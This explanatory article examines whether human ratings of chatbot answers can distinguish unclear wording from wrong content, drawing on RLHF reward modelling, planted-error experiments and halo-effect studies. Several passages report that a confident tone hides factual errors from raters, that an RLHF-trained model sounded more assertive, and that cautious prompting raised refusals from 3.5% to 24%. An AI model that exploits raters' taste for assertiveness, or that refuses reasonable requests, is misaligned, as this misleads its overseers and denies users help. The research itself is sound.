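# Whether human ratings of AI outputs can tell unclear communication from poor content

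## Two ways an answer can fail, and what one rating records

Human ratings of AI outputs are people's judgments of answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use these ratings to compare models and train new ones. The raters may be crowd workers, hired experts or ordinary users, and each usually records one verdict per answer, either a score or a choice of one answer over another. A bad verdict has at least two possible causes. The answer may have been wrong or useless, or it may have contained something right and useful that the reader didn't find or understand. Anyone who wants to improve the answer or the model needs to know which cause was responsible.

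Suppose a driver has just put petrol into a diesel car and asks a chatbot whether she can drive home. The right advice is to leave the engine off and have the tank drained, because petrol deprives the fuel pump of the lubrication that diesel provides. Here are four answers she might get.

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | "No. Don't start the engine. Call a breakdown service and ask them to drain the tank." | "Petrol admixture degrades the lubricity on which the high-pressure pump depends, which contraindicates energising the supply circuit before evacuation of the tank." |
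| **Bad advice** | "Yes. Fill the rest of the tank with diesel to dilute the petrol, then drive home gently." | "As admixture effects scale with ratio, supplementary diesel and moderate-load operation restore nominal combustion conditions." |

The clear good answer saves her car. A mechanic would agree with the unclear good answer, but the driver may well turn the key while she is still trying to understand it. The clear bad answer could wreck the pump. The unclear bad answer might do less harm than the clear bad one because she cannot act on it.

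Suppose a rater who knows about cars scores all four answers from 1 to 5. The clear good answer gets a 5 and the unclear bad one a 1. The other two cause the difficulty. The rater might give the jargon-ridden answer a 3, crediting its advice but taking something off for the wording. The readable wrong answer might also get a 3, for plain wording with an error in the advice. The scores match, even though the first answer needs rewriting and the second gives advice nobody should follow. A rater who knows nothing about cars may do worse, giving both clear answers a 5 and both unclear ones a 2.

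### Content, presentation and aim

*Content* is the claims, reasoning, code or advice that an answer delivers. *Presentation* is the wording, order, length, formatting, grammar and tone it uses to deliver them. The *aim* is what the person who asked wanted the answer to achieve, in this case getting home without ruining a fuel pump. A *communication failure* happens when the content is good enough for the aim but the reader does not get it from the answer. A *content failure* happens when the content would not serve the aim even if the reader understood all of it. An answer can fail in both ways, as the fourth one does.

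Whether an answer communicates well depends on the reader and their aim. The good answer that fails the driver because it is unclear would serve a mechanic perfectly well. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) take the same idea from product design, where the international standard defines usability by how well "specified users" can achieve "specified goals". They argue that any evaluation of language models must at least separate style from substance, because people tend to mistake text that is easy to process for true text.

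Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, under which each contributes what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He sorted the more specific rules, his maxims, into four categories. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more. Under Quality, they should say what is true and adequately supported by evidence, and under Relation, they should be relevant. Manner concerns how they say it, and its rules are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, to be brief and to be orderly. Roughly, Manner covers presentation and the other three categories cover content.

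An overlong answer doesn't fit neatly into that mapping, because it may break Quantity, by including facts that nobody needed, or Manner, by using forty words for advice that needed ten. Grice also remarked that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false. A rating scale doesn't rank faults this way unless someone writes the ranking into the instructions.

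Unclear writing is only one kind of weak presentation, and studies of presentation often concern other kinds. The clear good answer about the diesel car is short, plain and free of formatting. A rater who likes headings, bullet points and a sympathetic opening line might mark it down, even though it gave the driver everything she needed. So an experiment in which raters prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers shows that presentation affects ratings. It does not show that raters mark down good content because they can't understand it, since they may have understood the short version too.

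Fluency ratings don't settle the matter either. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a model judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) to rate fluency. Its instructions told the judge not to penalise plain or informal prose, or appropriate technical language merely because it is harder to understand. That rule is sensible for measuring fluency, but it means a text can be rated fluent even when a particular reader can't understand it. The word "content" can also mislead. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) asked human raters to focus on "the quality of the content", but defined quality as how human-like, fluent and coherent the text seemed, which is mostly presentation under the definitions above.

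### How ratings become training signals

Ratings come in two main formats. In the first, the rater scores one answer at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple example of a 1-to-5 scale on which 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful", 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. These labels mix content and presentation. No score on this scale describes the unclear good answer about the diesel car, which is entirely correct but thoroughly confusing. The closest is 2, which also fits an answer that is half wrong.

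In the second format, which is more common for training, the rater sees two answers to the same question and says which is better, sometimes with a degree of preference from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers often discard the degree and keep only the winner. They can also turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to a question with a lower-scoring one. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be rated better than the other answer, perhaps because it was clearer or less wrong, and both may be false.

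What a rater pays attention to depends partly on the developer's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A pleasant but slightly wrong answer could therefore win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, even if raters judged its content the same way both times. Instructions also don't control everything that affects a rating. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments people make under time pressure and in a cultural context, and warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

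To turn a pile of choices into numbers, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer $i$ a single strength score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. (For comparing whole models, the same formula gives one score per model, and analysts can add terms for presentation to it.)

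A *reward model* learns to produce such scores for answers that no human has rated. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that returns one number for a question and an answer, and shows it many pairs with a known winner. For each pair the training procedure computes the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

and adjusts the model to make it smaller. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 2.13 when the loser leads by 2. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason why the winner won.

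Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions, then collects human preferences and trains the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. In that last step the reward model stands in for the raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the reward model's score "represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". If raters preferred answers that were easier to read, training will push the language model towards readability, whatever the developer meant to reward. A later section examines how far reward models in practice inherit the mixture of qualities behind raters' preferences.

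### Why one number cannot show the cause

The problem is partly one of arithmetic. Suppose that a rater scores content and presentation in her head, each from 1 to 5, and reports the average:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{content} + 0.5 \times \text{presentation}.$$

The unclear good answer scores 5 for content and 1 for presentation, and the clear bad answer scores 1 and 5, so both average 3. So do answers that score 4 and 2, 2 and 4, or 3 and 3. Someone who sees only the 3 cannot tell which pair of scores produced it. Combining the scores differently does not help much. Multiplying them still gives the two answers the same rating. Weighting content at 0.8 and presentation at 0.2 separates the two diesel answers, at 4.2 and 1.8, but creates new ties elsewhere. For example, content 4 with presentation 1 and content 3 with presentation 5 both score 3.4.

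Pairwise choices hide the cause just as well. With the equal-weight scores as strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula, the clear good answer (5) beats the unclear good answer (3) about 88% of the time, and it beats the clear bad answer (3) exactly as often, even though the unclear answer loses because of its jargon and the bad answer because of its advice.

More votes would measure the total more exactly but would not show what makes it up. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. For preference data, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines the test as whether an infinite and exhaustive set of choices could reveal the underlying reward, or at least one that leads to the same behaviour. Under suitable assumptions, such a set can reveal the total but not its make-up. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*,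 show that the difference in total reward between two answers is recoverable if, among other things, nothing unobserved influences both which answers a person sees and how that person judges them.

A second obstacle appears when a researcher does not know the weights and tries to learn them from many answers. Imagine a dataset in which every answer with good content is also well presented, and to the same degree, so that content always equals presentation. Write $w$ for the weight on content. Then

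$$w \times \text{content} + (1-w) \times \text{presentation} = \text{content}$$

for every value of $w$. A rater who cares only about substance and a rater who cares only about polish would leave identical records. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the general condition: to separate two features of a text, the data must contain all their combinations. If the features are perfectly correlated, nobody can disentangle their effects, and if they are strongly correlated it takes a great deal of data. The worry is realistic, since a more capable model will plausibly both know more and write better. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) adds that a learned reward may predict held-out preferences almost perfectly while it relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause.

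Who the raters are can also make it harder to separate communication from content. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon because they want detail. If we pool their ratings with everyone else's, jargon may look like a virtue in general, even though the stranded driver would not want it.

One of two ways to separate the effects of presentation and content is to change one and hold the other fixed. A researcher could keep the advice to leave the engine off, rewrite the jargon in plain English, and have comparable raters score both versions. A consistent difference in scores would come from presentation. The researcher could also keep the plain English and swap in the bad advice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this kind over data collected from ordinary use. Holding content fixed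 is difficult, though. Lambert illustrates formatting with two answers on how to sleep better, a single sentence and a structured list, but the list also recommends morning light, which the sentence never mentions. If raters preferred the list, the reason could be the bullets or the extra advice. Even a clean experiment shows only how ratings respond on average, so it can't explain why a particular answer got a 2 in ordinary use.

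Telling unclear communication from poor content requires measuring the two separately. A mechanic can judge whether the advice is sound, and a driver who has read the answer can say what she would do next. If the mechanic approves but the driver would start the car against that advice, the answer communicated poorly. Asking one rater for two scores is cheaper, but it works only if the rater judges the two independently, and an overall impression can influence both scores (the halo effect).

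### When clear and correct pull against each other

One may object that unclear communication and poor content cannot always be separated, even in principle. For example, an eight-year-old might ask what a black hole is and get an accurate explanation in terms of spacetime curvature and event horizons, but understand none of it. The aim was for her to understand, so the answer has failed and a low rating would be fair. It seems odd to insist that its content was good.

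The rating would be fair, but the cause still matters because the remedy differs. If the account is right and the child cannot follow it, the model should say the same thing in words she knows, perhaps with a comparison to something familiar. If the account is wrong, simpler words would only help her believe it. By the definitions above, the first case is a communication failure, since the content would have served the child if she had understood it. The objection is still partly right when any version she could follow would have to leave out part of what made the original accurate. Whoever rewrites it must then decide what an eight-year-old needs to know about black holes, which is a decision about content. A rater can still report separately whether the account was true and whether the child followed it, even if no one can make it easier to follow without affecting its accuracy.

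## Experiments that plant errors or change the wording

An experimenter who plants a fault in an answer knows what is wrong with it before anyone rates it. She can add factual errors to fluent prose, or bad grammar to good advice, and measure how much each lowers the ratings. Wu and Aji (2023) did both with chatbot answers in *Style Over Substance*. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how best to deal with stress, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each.

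GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer, each at about 100 words and again at about 50. Four kinds differed in their facts: one was correct, one had a single minor error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two were correct but imitated learners of English, one an advanced learner who misspells words and the other an intermediate learner with poor grammar. Wu and Aji read the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had failed to include the intended errors. In their example about stress, a reader needs no medical training to see that the poor-grammar answer gives better advice than the fluent answer with major errors. The fluent answer recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga, a combination of Flute-playing and Yoga", while the poor-grammar answer includes the words "you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation, get with plenty sleep".

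Wu and Aji compared 12 kinds of answer in all 66 possible pairs, showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions, which made 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 American crowd workers, who judged about 14 comparisons each and could pick a winner or declare a tie. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the questions' topics.

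### Fluent and wrong, or clumsy and right

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and after each comparison the winner takes up to 32 points from the loser, more for an upset than for an expected win. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two kinds of answer, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

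where a tie counts as half a win. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
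| Correct, with spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among the 100-word answers, the crowd rated the fluent ones with major errors 1025 and the correct ones with bad grammar 1015. By the rating formula, the fluent answer would win about 51% of the time. The experts rated the same two kinds 892 and 1108 respectively, so the correct answer would win about 78% of the time.

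The crowd marked answers down for both faults, but by nearly the same amount. A correct, well-written answer would beat the fluent wrong one about 59% of the time and the correct but clumsy one about 61% of the time. As with the two diesel answers in the previous section, which each scored 3, someone who saw only the crowd's ratings could not tell bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee, from sound advice in broken English.

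Wu and Aji go further in their abstract, reporting that factually wrong answers were rated higher than short or ungrammatical ones. The two model judges did rate wrong answers above ungrammatical ones (861 against 771 for GPT-4, and 979 against 904 for Anthropic's Claude-1). The difference is negligible for the crowd raters, and the claim about grammar is mostly false for the experts, who rated ungrammatical answers above those with several minor factual errors or with major ones, but below those with a single minor error.

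The claim about length is better supported. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its rating from the crowd by 121 points, whereas adding major factual errors to a 100-word answer lowered it by only 66. With the experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and adding major errors lowered it by 270. But a 50-word answer also has room for less advice, so some of the penalty for brevity may be a fair judgment of content.

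The expert sample is small. Each kind of answer appeared in at least 28 of the experts' comparisons and about 33 on average. Any two particular kinds were compared directly only about three times, so the 78% is derived from ratings based on comparisons with all the other kinds. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the standard error is roughly 60 points for an expert rating and 12 for a crowd rating. The crowd's 10-point gap is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The experts' 216-point gap is probably real, but the expected win rate behind it could plausibly be anything from the high fifties to about 90%. The crowd and the experts also agreed poorly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

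The design has two other limits. First, GPT-4 wrote each answer from scratch, so the answers can differ in content as well as grammar. The ungrammatical answer about stress, for instance, adds advice to avoid alcohol and nicotine. Second, Wu and Aji varied length for every fault but never combined factual errors with bad grammar, so nobody can check whether the two penalties add up or whether raters stop reading closely once they meet broken English.

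Bad grammar is also a mild test of communication, because most readers can work out what "get with plenty sleep" means. The crowd raters probably gave lower ratings to advice they had understood, rather than failing to find the good advice in an answer.

### Asking about accuracy and language separately

Wu and Aji suspected that asking for a single verdict contributed to the problem. They repeated the comparisons but had raters judge separately which answer was better on accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth) and language (clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone). If raters could keep these apart, fluent but wrong answers should score badly on accuracy and well on language, and clumsy but correct answers should do the reverse.

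| 100-word answer | Accuracy: crowd | Accuracy: experts | Accuracy: GPT-4 | Language: crowd | Language: experts | Language: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 | 1036 | 1109 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors | about 1030 | 963 | 794 | 1023 | 1010 | 995 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1076 | 1018 | 991 | 992 | 560 |

(The figure of about 1030 follows by subtraction from the other eleven crowd ratings, since the twelve average 1000.)

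The crowd's accuracy ratings hardly differ from its overall ratings. Even when asked specifically about accuracy, the crowd rated fluent wrong answers the same as or slightly higher than clumsy right ones. It also rated 50-word answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy, against 963 for correct answers of the same length. Asking about accuracy separately doesn't help if raters don't distinguish it from fluency, and these raters seem not to have checked the facts.

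The experts did better on accuracy, rating the clumsy right answers 1076 and the fluent wrong ones 963. But they rated the two about the same on language, at 992 and 1010, even though each clumsy answer was meant to contain five or more language errors and the fluent ones had none planted. Compared with the correct answer, factual errors lowered the language rating by 99 points and bad grammar lowered it by 117. This looks like a halo effect, though with so few expert comparisons it could also be noise.

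GPT-4 separated the two faults much more sharply, rating the clumsy answers far below the fluent wrong ones on language. But factual errors lowered its language ratings too, by 420 points, perhaps partly because the definition of language quality included coherence, and an answer that recommends Floga is less coherent.

Wu and Aji also found that when GPT-4 was asked for all three judgments in one prompt, it rated answers with one minor factual error above short correct answers for accuracy, but when asked about accuracy alone, it ranked the short correct answers first. The human raters answered all three questions on one form, which is closer to the single prompt, where GPT-4 did worse. Wu and Aji did not try giving each question to a different group of people.

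### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, started with ordinary model outputs and asked which faults the overall score reflects. They drew up ten yes-or-no error types, partly from Grice's maxims. Four concern whether the answer is true and to the point: factual errors, misreporting what the request said, self-contradiction and irrelevance. The others are refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, repetition, poor grammar or spelling, harmful content, and acting like a person (for example, by offering to make a phone call). None of the ten covers whether the reader could follow the answer, because they dropped ease of understanding, which was on an earlier list they worked from, as too subjective.

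The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. They came from four language models and from the datasets' human-written references. One group of crowd workers marked the errors, and a different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Hosking and colleagues then used lasso regression to predict the overall score from the error marks. Each weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present and the others are unchanged. Lasso regression shrinks weak weights to exactly zero.

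Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misreporting the request had much smaller ones. The other four types were the rarest, at under 1% of outputs. Poor grammar was one of them, and because the models seldom made grammatical mistakes, its zero weight doesn't show that raters are indifferent to grammar.

The small weight on factual errors has three possible explanations. The people who gave overall scores may care little about truth. They may also have missed errors that would have bothered them, because they were not told to check anything. Or the people who marked errors, who were supposed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, may have done so unreliably. That would have made their marks noisy, and noise in a predictor pulls its weight towards zero. Agreement among them was lowest for factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1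 is perfect) and highest for refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

A side experiment is consistent with raters having missed errors. The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and these matched the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did in almost every category. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors primes a rater to count them. The match may also be closer partly because the same person gave both the marks and the scores.

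### Right answers under the wrong question

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. For example, a request to summarise a news story might be followed by a correct recipe for sloe gin. More than 97% of the time, raters scored the misplaced answer lower.

The check also tested whether raters can judge each quality separately, because placing an answer under the wrong request makes it irrelevant but no less accurate. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, and gave the example that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and fail on relevance. Raters correctly marked the misplaced answers down for irrelevance and for misreporting the request, and correctly did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. But they also reported more factual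 errors and more self-contradictions, though neither depends on the request.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression that an answer is bad and then find more faults in it. Some raters may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong as a reply to this question", despite the instructions. Either way, raters who mark an answer as factually wrong may be objecting to something else. Here they were objecting to its relevance, which is also a matter of content, so the test shows one judgment of content biasing another. Hosking and colleagues had to change the wording to learn whether it also biases judgments of content.

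### Changing the tone also changes the content

The researchers varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions. The four instructions were to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short words as if talking to a child, and to use long words and technical terms. They collected 1,500 outputs from five models, including baseline outputs produced without any of these instructions. Separate groups of crowd workers marked the errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and how complex each answer was.

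The tone of the answers changed as intended, but so did their content. Refusals rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe at baseline. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. If raters score the cautious answer lower, they may be reacting to its hesitant tone or to the missing recipe.

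Hosking and colleagues anticipated this and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowd and the authors found each kind of error.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Misreports the request: crowd | Misreports the request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
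| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The authors marked factual errors twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowd marked them less than a third as often. If the instructions had changed only the content, and the crowd had judged that content without regard to tone, the two error rates should have risen and fallen together. This is good evidence that a confident tone hides errors from lay raters.

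The size of the effect is less certain. The authors knew what they were testing, and the 300 answers come to about 60 per instruction before removing refusals. The doubling is from roughly 6 faulty answers out of 48 to 14 out of 57, which could be chance. The percentages also don't show whether the crowd and the authors objected to the same answers.

Complexity had a much smaller effect. The crowd reported factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex answers, and gave the complex ones slightly higher overall scores. If raters penalized answers for being hard to follow, the complex ones should have scored lower. The driver who received the jargon about fuel-pump lubricity might have been unusual in minding it. Another possibility is that raters can enjoy long words in a product description because they don't have to act on it, so any confusion has no consequences for them.

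Hosking and colleagues also report that more assertive answers received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The researchers call this result preliminary because the models differed in more than their training on human preferences.

### Results from 2023 and later models

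Both sets of experiments used 2023 models. Wu and Aji published their study at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025, but the findings were the same and there was no new test. Nobody appears to have repeated either set of experiments with human raters and current models. In *REPA* (2025), which draws partly on Hosking and colleagues, three native Russian speakers compared pairs of model answers on ten error types. The study extends the method to another language, but it did not plant errors or change the tone.

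More recent evidence suggests that raters still have difficulty identifying accurately what is wrong with a text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers who had passed a qualification task marked faulty passages in texts. The researchers reviewed 108 of these annotations and judged only 45.3% fully correct. The rest included partly correct marks and real problems assigned to the wrong category.

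The age of the models probably matters more for the bad grammar than for the factual errors. Current chatbots rarely write like an intermediate learner of English, so crowd workers today rarely have to choose between a factual error like Floga and broken grammar. The chatbots' factual errors are also likely to be harder to spot than the ten cups of coffee. If raters missed obvious errors in 2023, there is little reason to expect them to catch subtler ones without help.

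### Rewriting a text and keeping its content

In both 2023 studies a language model wrote each version from scratch, which let the content vary between versions. Editing an existing text should change the content less, though that depends on the editor. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took paragraphs from natural language processing papers and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, improve them with prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 original paragraphs with their rewrites, with two researchers judging each pair.

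On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favour the rewrite, the average rating was −0.44 for clarity, −0.25 for excitement and −0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness average is close enough to zero to be chance. Readers found the rewrites clearer but did not noticeably trust them more, as we would expect if they can separate presentation from content.

It is weak evidence of that, however. Miletić and Falk defined a trustworthy text as one that presents its arguments clearly, reliably and credibly, so both scales partly measure clarity. They also note that models often remove references when they improve a paragraph. A researcher might have trusted a rewrite more for its wording and less for its missing citations, with the two effects nearly cancelling out. Miletić and Falk also did not ask the readers whether the claims were right.

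In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) controlled content more tightly. They collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors were told not to change the content, and they didn't know enough economics to do so. The students checked that the edits preserved their meaning, and Feld, the only economist among the three researchers, confirmed that the students had not added improvements of their own.

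Eighteen writing professionals and 30 economists then each judged five edited and five original papers, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The writing professionals rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists, who were judging academic quality, rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points. They also put their chance of accepting an edited paper for a conference 8.4 percentage points higher than the roughly 59% they gave the originals. The estimated gains were larger for papers that were badly written to begin with, at 11 points for conference acceptance against about 6 for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

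This experiment comes closer than any of the chatbot experiments to testing good content in poor wording. The ideas were the same, and ratings rose when the prose improved. The economists may have missed a paper's contribution in the original and found it in the edited version, in which case the editing fixed a communication failure and the higher rating was deserved. Or they may have understood both versions equally well and given extra credit for polish. The median economist spent four and a half minutes on a paper, and could easily have missed something in that time.

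A comprehension test would have helped to decide between them. Feld and colleagues cite one study with such a test, in which undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better, and were more confident that they understood them, after someone had improved the writing. They also cite contrary evidence from a 1980 experiment, in which Armstrong altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers. His results suggested that academics thought less of the clearer versions. Feld and colleagues note that his sample was small and that attitudes to plain language have changed since then. But some readers in some fields may take difficulty as a sign of depth.

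### The same essay with worse spelling

Education researchers have run this kind of experiment since the 1920s, because teachers worry that handwriting affects the marks they give for content. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined the results of 17 papers. In a typical study, a researcher makes two versions of a student's essay with the same content, one with errors and one without, and has different teachers mark each.

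On average, spelling errors lowered an essay's mark by 0.38 standard deviations, grammar errors by 0.56, and poor but readable handwriting by 0.76. A drop of 0.56 would move an essay from the middle of the class to about the 29th percentile. Each average comes from only five to nine experiments.

In seven of the ten comparisons on spelling and grammar, markers were told to score the quality of the content, not the writing, and in six of those seven the mark still fell. In one study, misspelling 3% of the words lowered an essay's mark by 0.59 standard deviations. In the seventh comparison, 13% of the words were misspelled and the mark didn't fall, so the penalty doesn't simply grow with the number of mistakes. None of the studies that asked for a content mark trained the markers first, so we can't tell from them whether training would have prevented the lower marks.

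Graham and colleagues also looked at studies in which researchers typed up handwritten essays with all their errors intact. The typed copies scored 0.48 standard deviations lower, even though they were easier to read. In one study they describe, markers said they preferred scoring handwritten work and seemed to give it the benefit of the doubt. The researchers suggested that markers expected more polish from a typed page. A more legible presentation can therefore lower a rating. Chatbot answers always look typed, so readers may expect them to be polished.

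Graham and colleagues cite a 1929 article by Sheppard that describes three ways a marker might react to a messy paper. He may give up partway and assign a low grade. He may see the mess at a glance and, without reading the paper, give the grade he thinks the student deserves. Or he may read to the end and think less of the answer because of its flaws. In the first two cases the marker doesn't read some or all of the content, and in the third he reads it but discounts it. All three can result in the same mark, and nobody in these studies recorded which one had occurred.

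### Lay and expert raters

Wu and Aji's experts were far better than the crowd at telling fluent answers with errors from clumsy but accurate ones. Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves and found factual errors at nearly five times the crowd's rate at baseline. Subject knowledge was not the obvious difference in either case, so these results don't show that content ratings need experts. Wu and Aji's experts had degrees and about two minutes per comparison. Hosking and colleagues had a reason to be thorough, while their crowd workers received 60 pence for checking two answers against the whole list of errors, which works out to under three minutes at the typical hourly earnings. A patient lay rater with a search engine might have caught much of what the crowd missed.

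Wording also affects the judgment of subject experts. The economists in *Writing Matters* all had doctorates in the field and regularly reviewed papers for journals, but six hours of editing still changed their judgment of academic quality. On average, the editing raised their rating of the writing by 0.20 standard deviations, exactly as much as it raised their rating of the paper's overall quality, so asking an expert for two scores may not separate writing from content. The same edits raised the writing professionals' rating of the writing three times as much. Only 6 of the 30 economists guessed that the study was about writing.

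## Separate scores for content and writing

Translation researchers and essay markers have scored content and writing separately for decades. But a rater who has already decided an answer is good may give it high scores for both without judging each on its own.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character. In one group of officers' ratings, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence and 0.39 with leadership. (A correlation of 0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.) Thorndike thought such correlations were "too high and too even". A man's build is weak evidence of his mental abilities, so the officers had probably formed a general opinion of each man and let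 it affect every score. He compared this to a halo around the whole person, and psychologists still call it the halo effect.

### How one impression links two scores

Suppose a rater scores a large batch of chatbot answers for content and for writing. In this batch the two qualities are unrelated, so a well-written answer is no more likely than a badly written one to be right. But she also forms a general impression $H$ of each answer, perhaps because she likes its friendly opening, and adds it to both scores:

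$$\text{content score} = C + H, \qquad \text{writing score} = W + H.$$

Let $C$, $W$ and $H$ vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 2, and the two scores have a covariance of 1, because $H$ is all they share. Their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.5.$$

The calculation doesn't work in reverse. Another rater with no halo at all would also produce a correlation of 0.5 if content and writing really did correlate at 0.5 in the answers she scored. That is quite likely to happen, since good content and good writing often occur together. More generally, let $\rho$ be the true correlation between the two qualities, $h$ the variance of the impression and $e$ the variance of any random error in each score. The scores then correlate at

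$$r = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h + e}.$$

| True correlation ($\rho$) | Shared impression ($h$) | Random error ($e$) | Correlation between scores ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have a low correlation despite a strong halo. In one, outputs with better content tend to have worse writing, and in the other, careless scoring lowers the correlation.

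Thorndike could call a correlation of 0.31 between ratings of physique and intelligence too high because he had other grounds for thinking the two were nearly unrelated. Anyone who suspects a halo effect needs similar outside information. Planted errors provide it, so when Wu and Aji's experts marked down the language of answers that had only factual errors planted in them, the lower scores suggested a halo effect.

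### Meaning and fluency in translation

Machine translation has one of the longest records of scoring content and writing separately. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes comparisons of translation systems that the American defence research agency ARPA funded in the early 1990s. Evaluators scored *fluency*, or how well the English read, without seeing what the text was supposed to say. They scored *adequacy*, or how much of the meaning was preserved, by comparing the output with a professional translation. Readers also answered multiple-choice questions about the translated texts, to test what they had understood.

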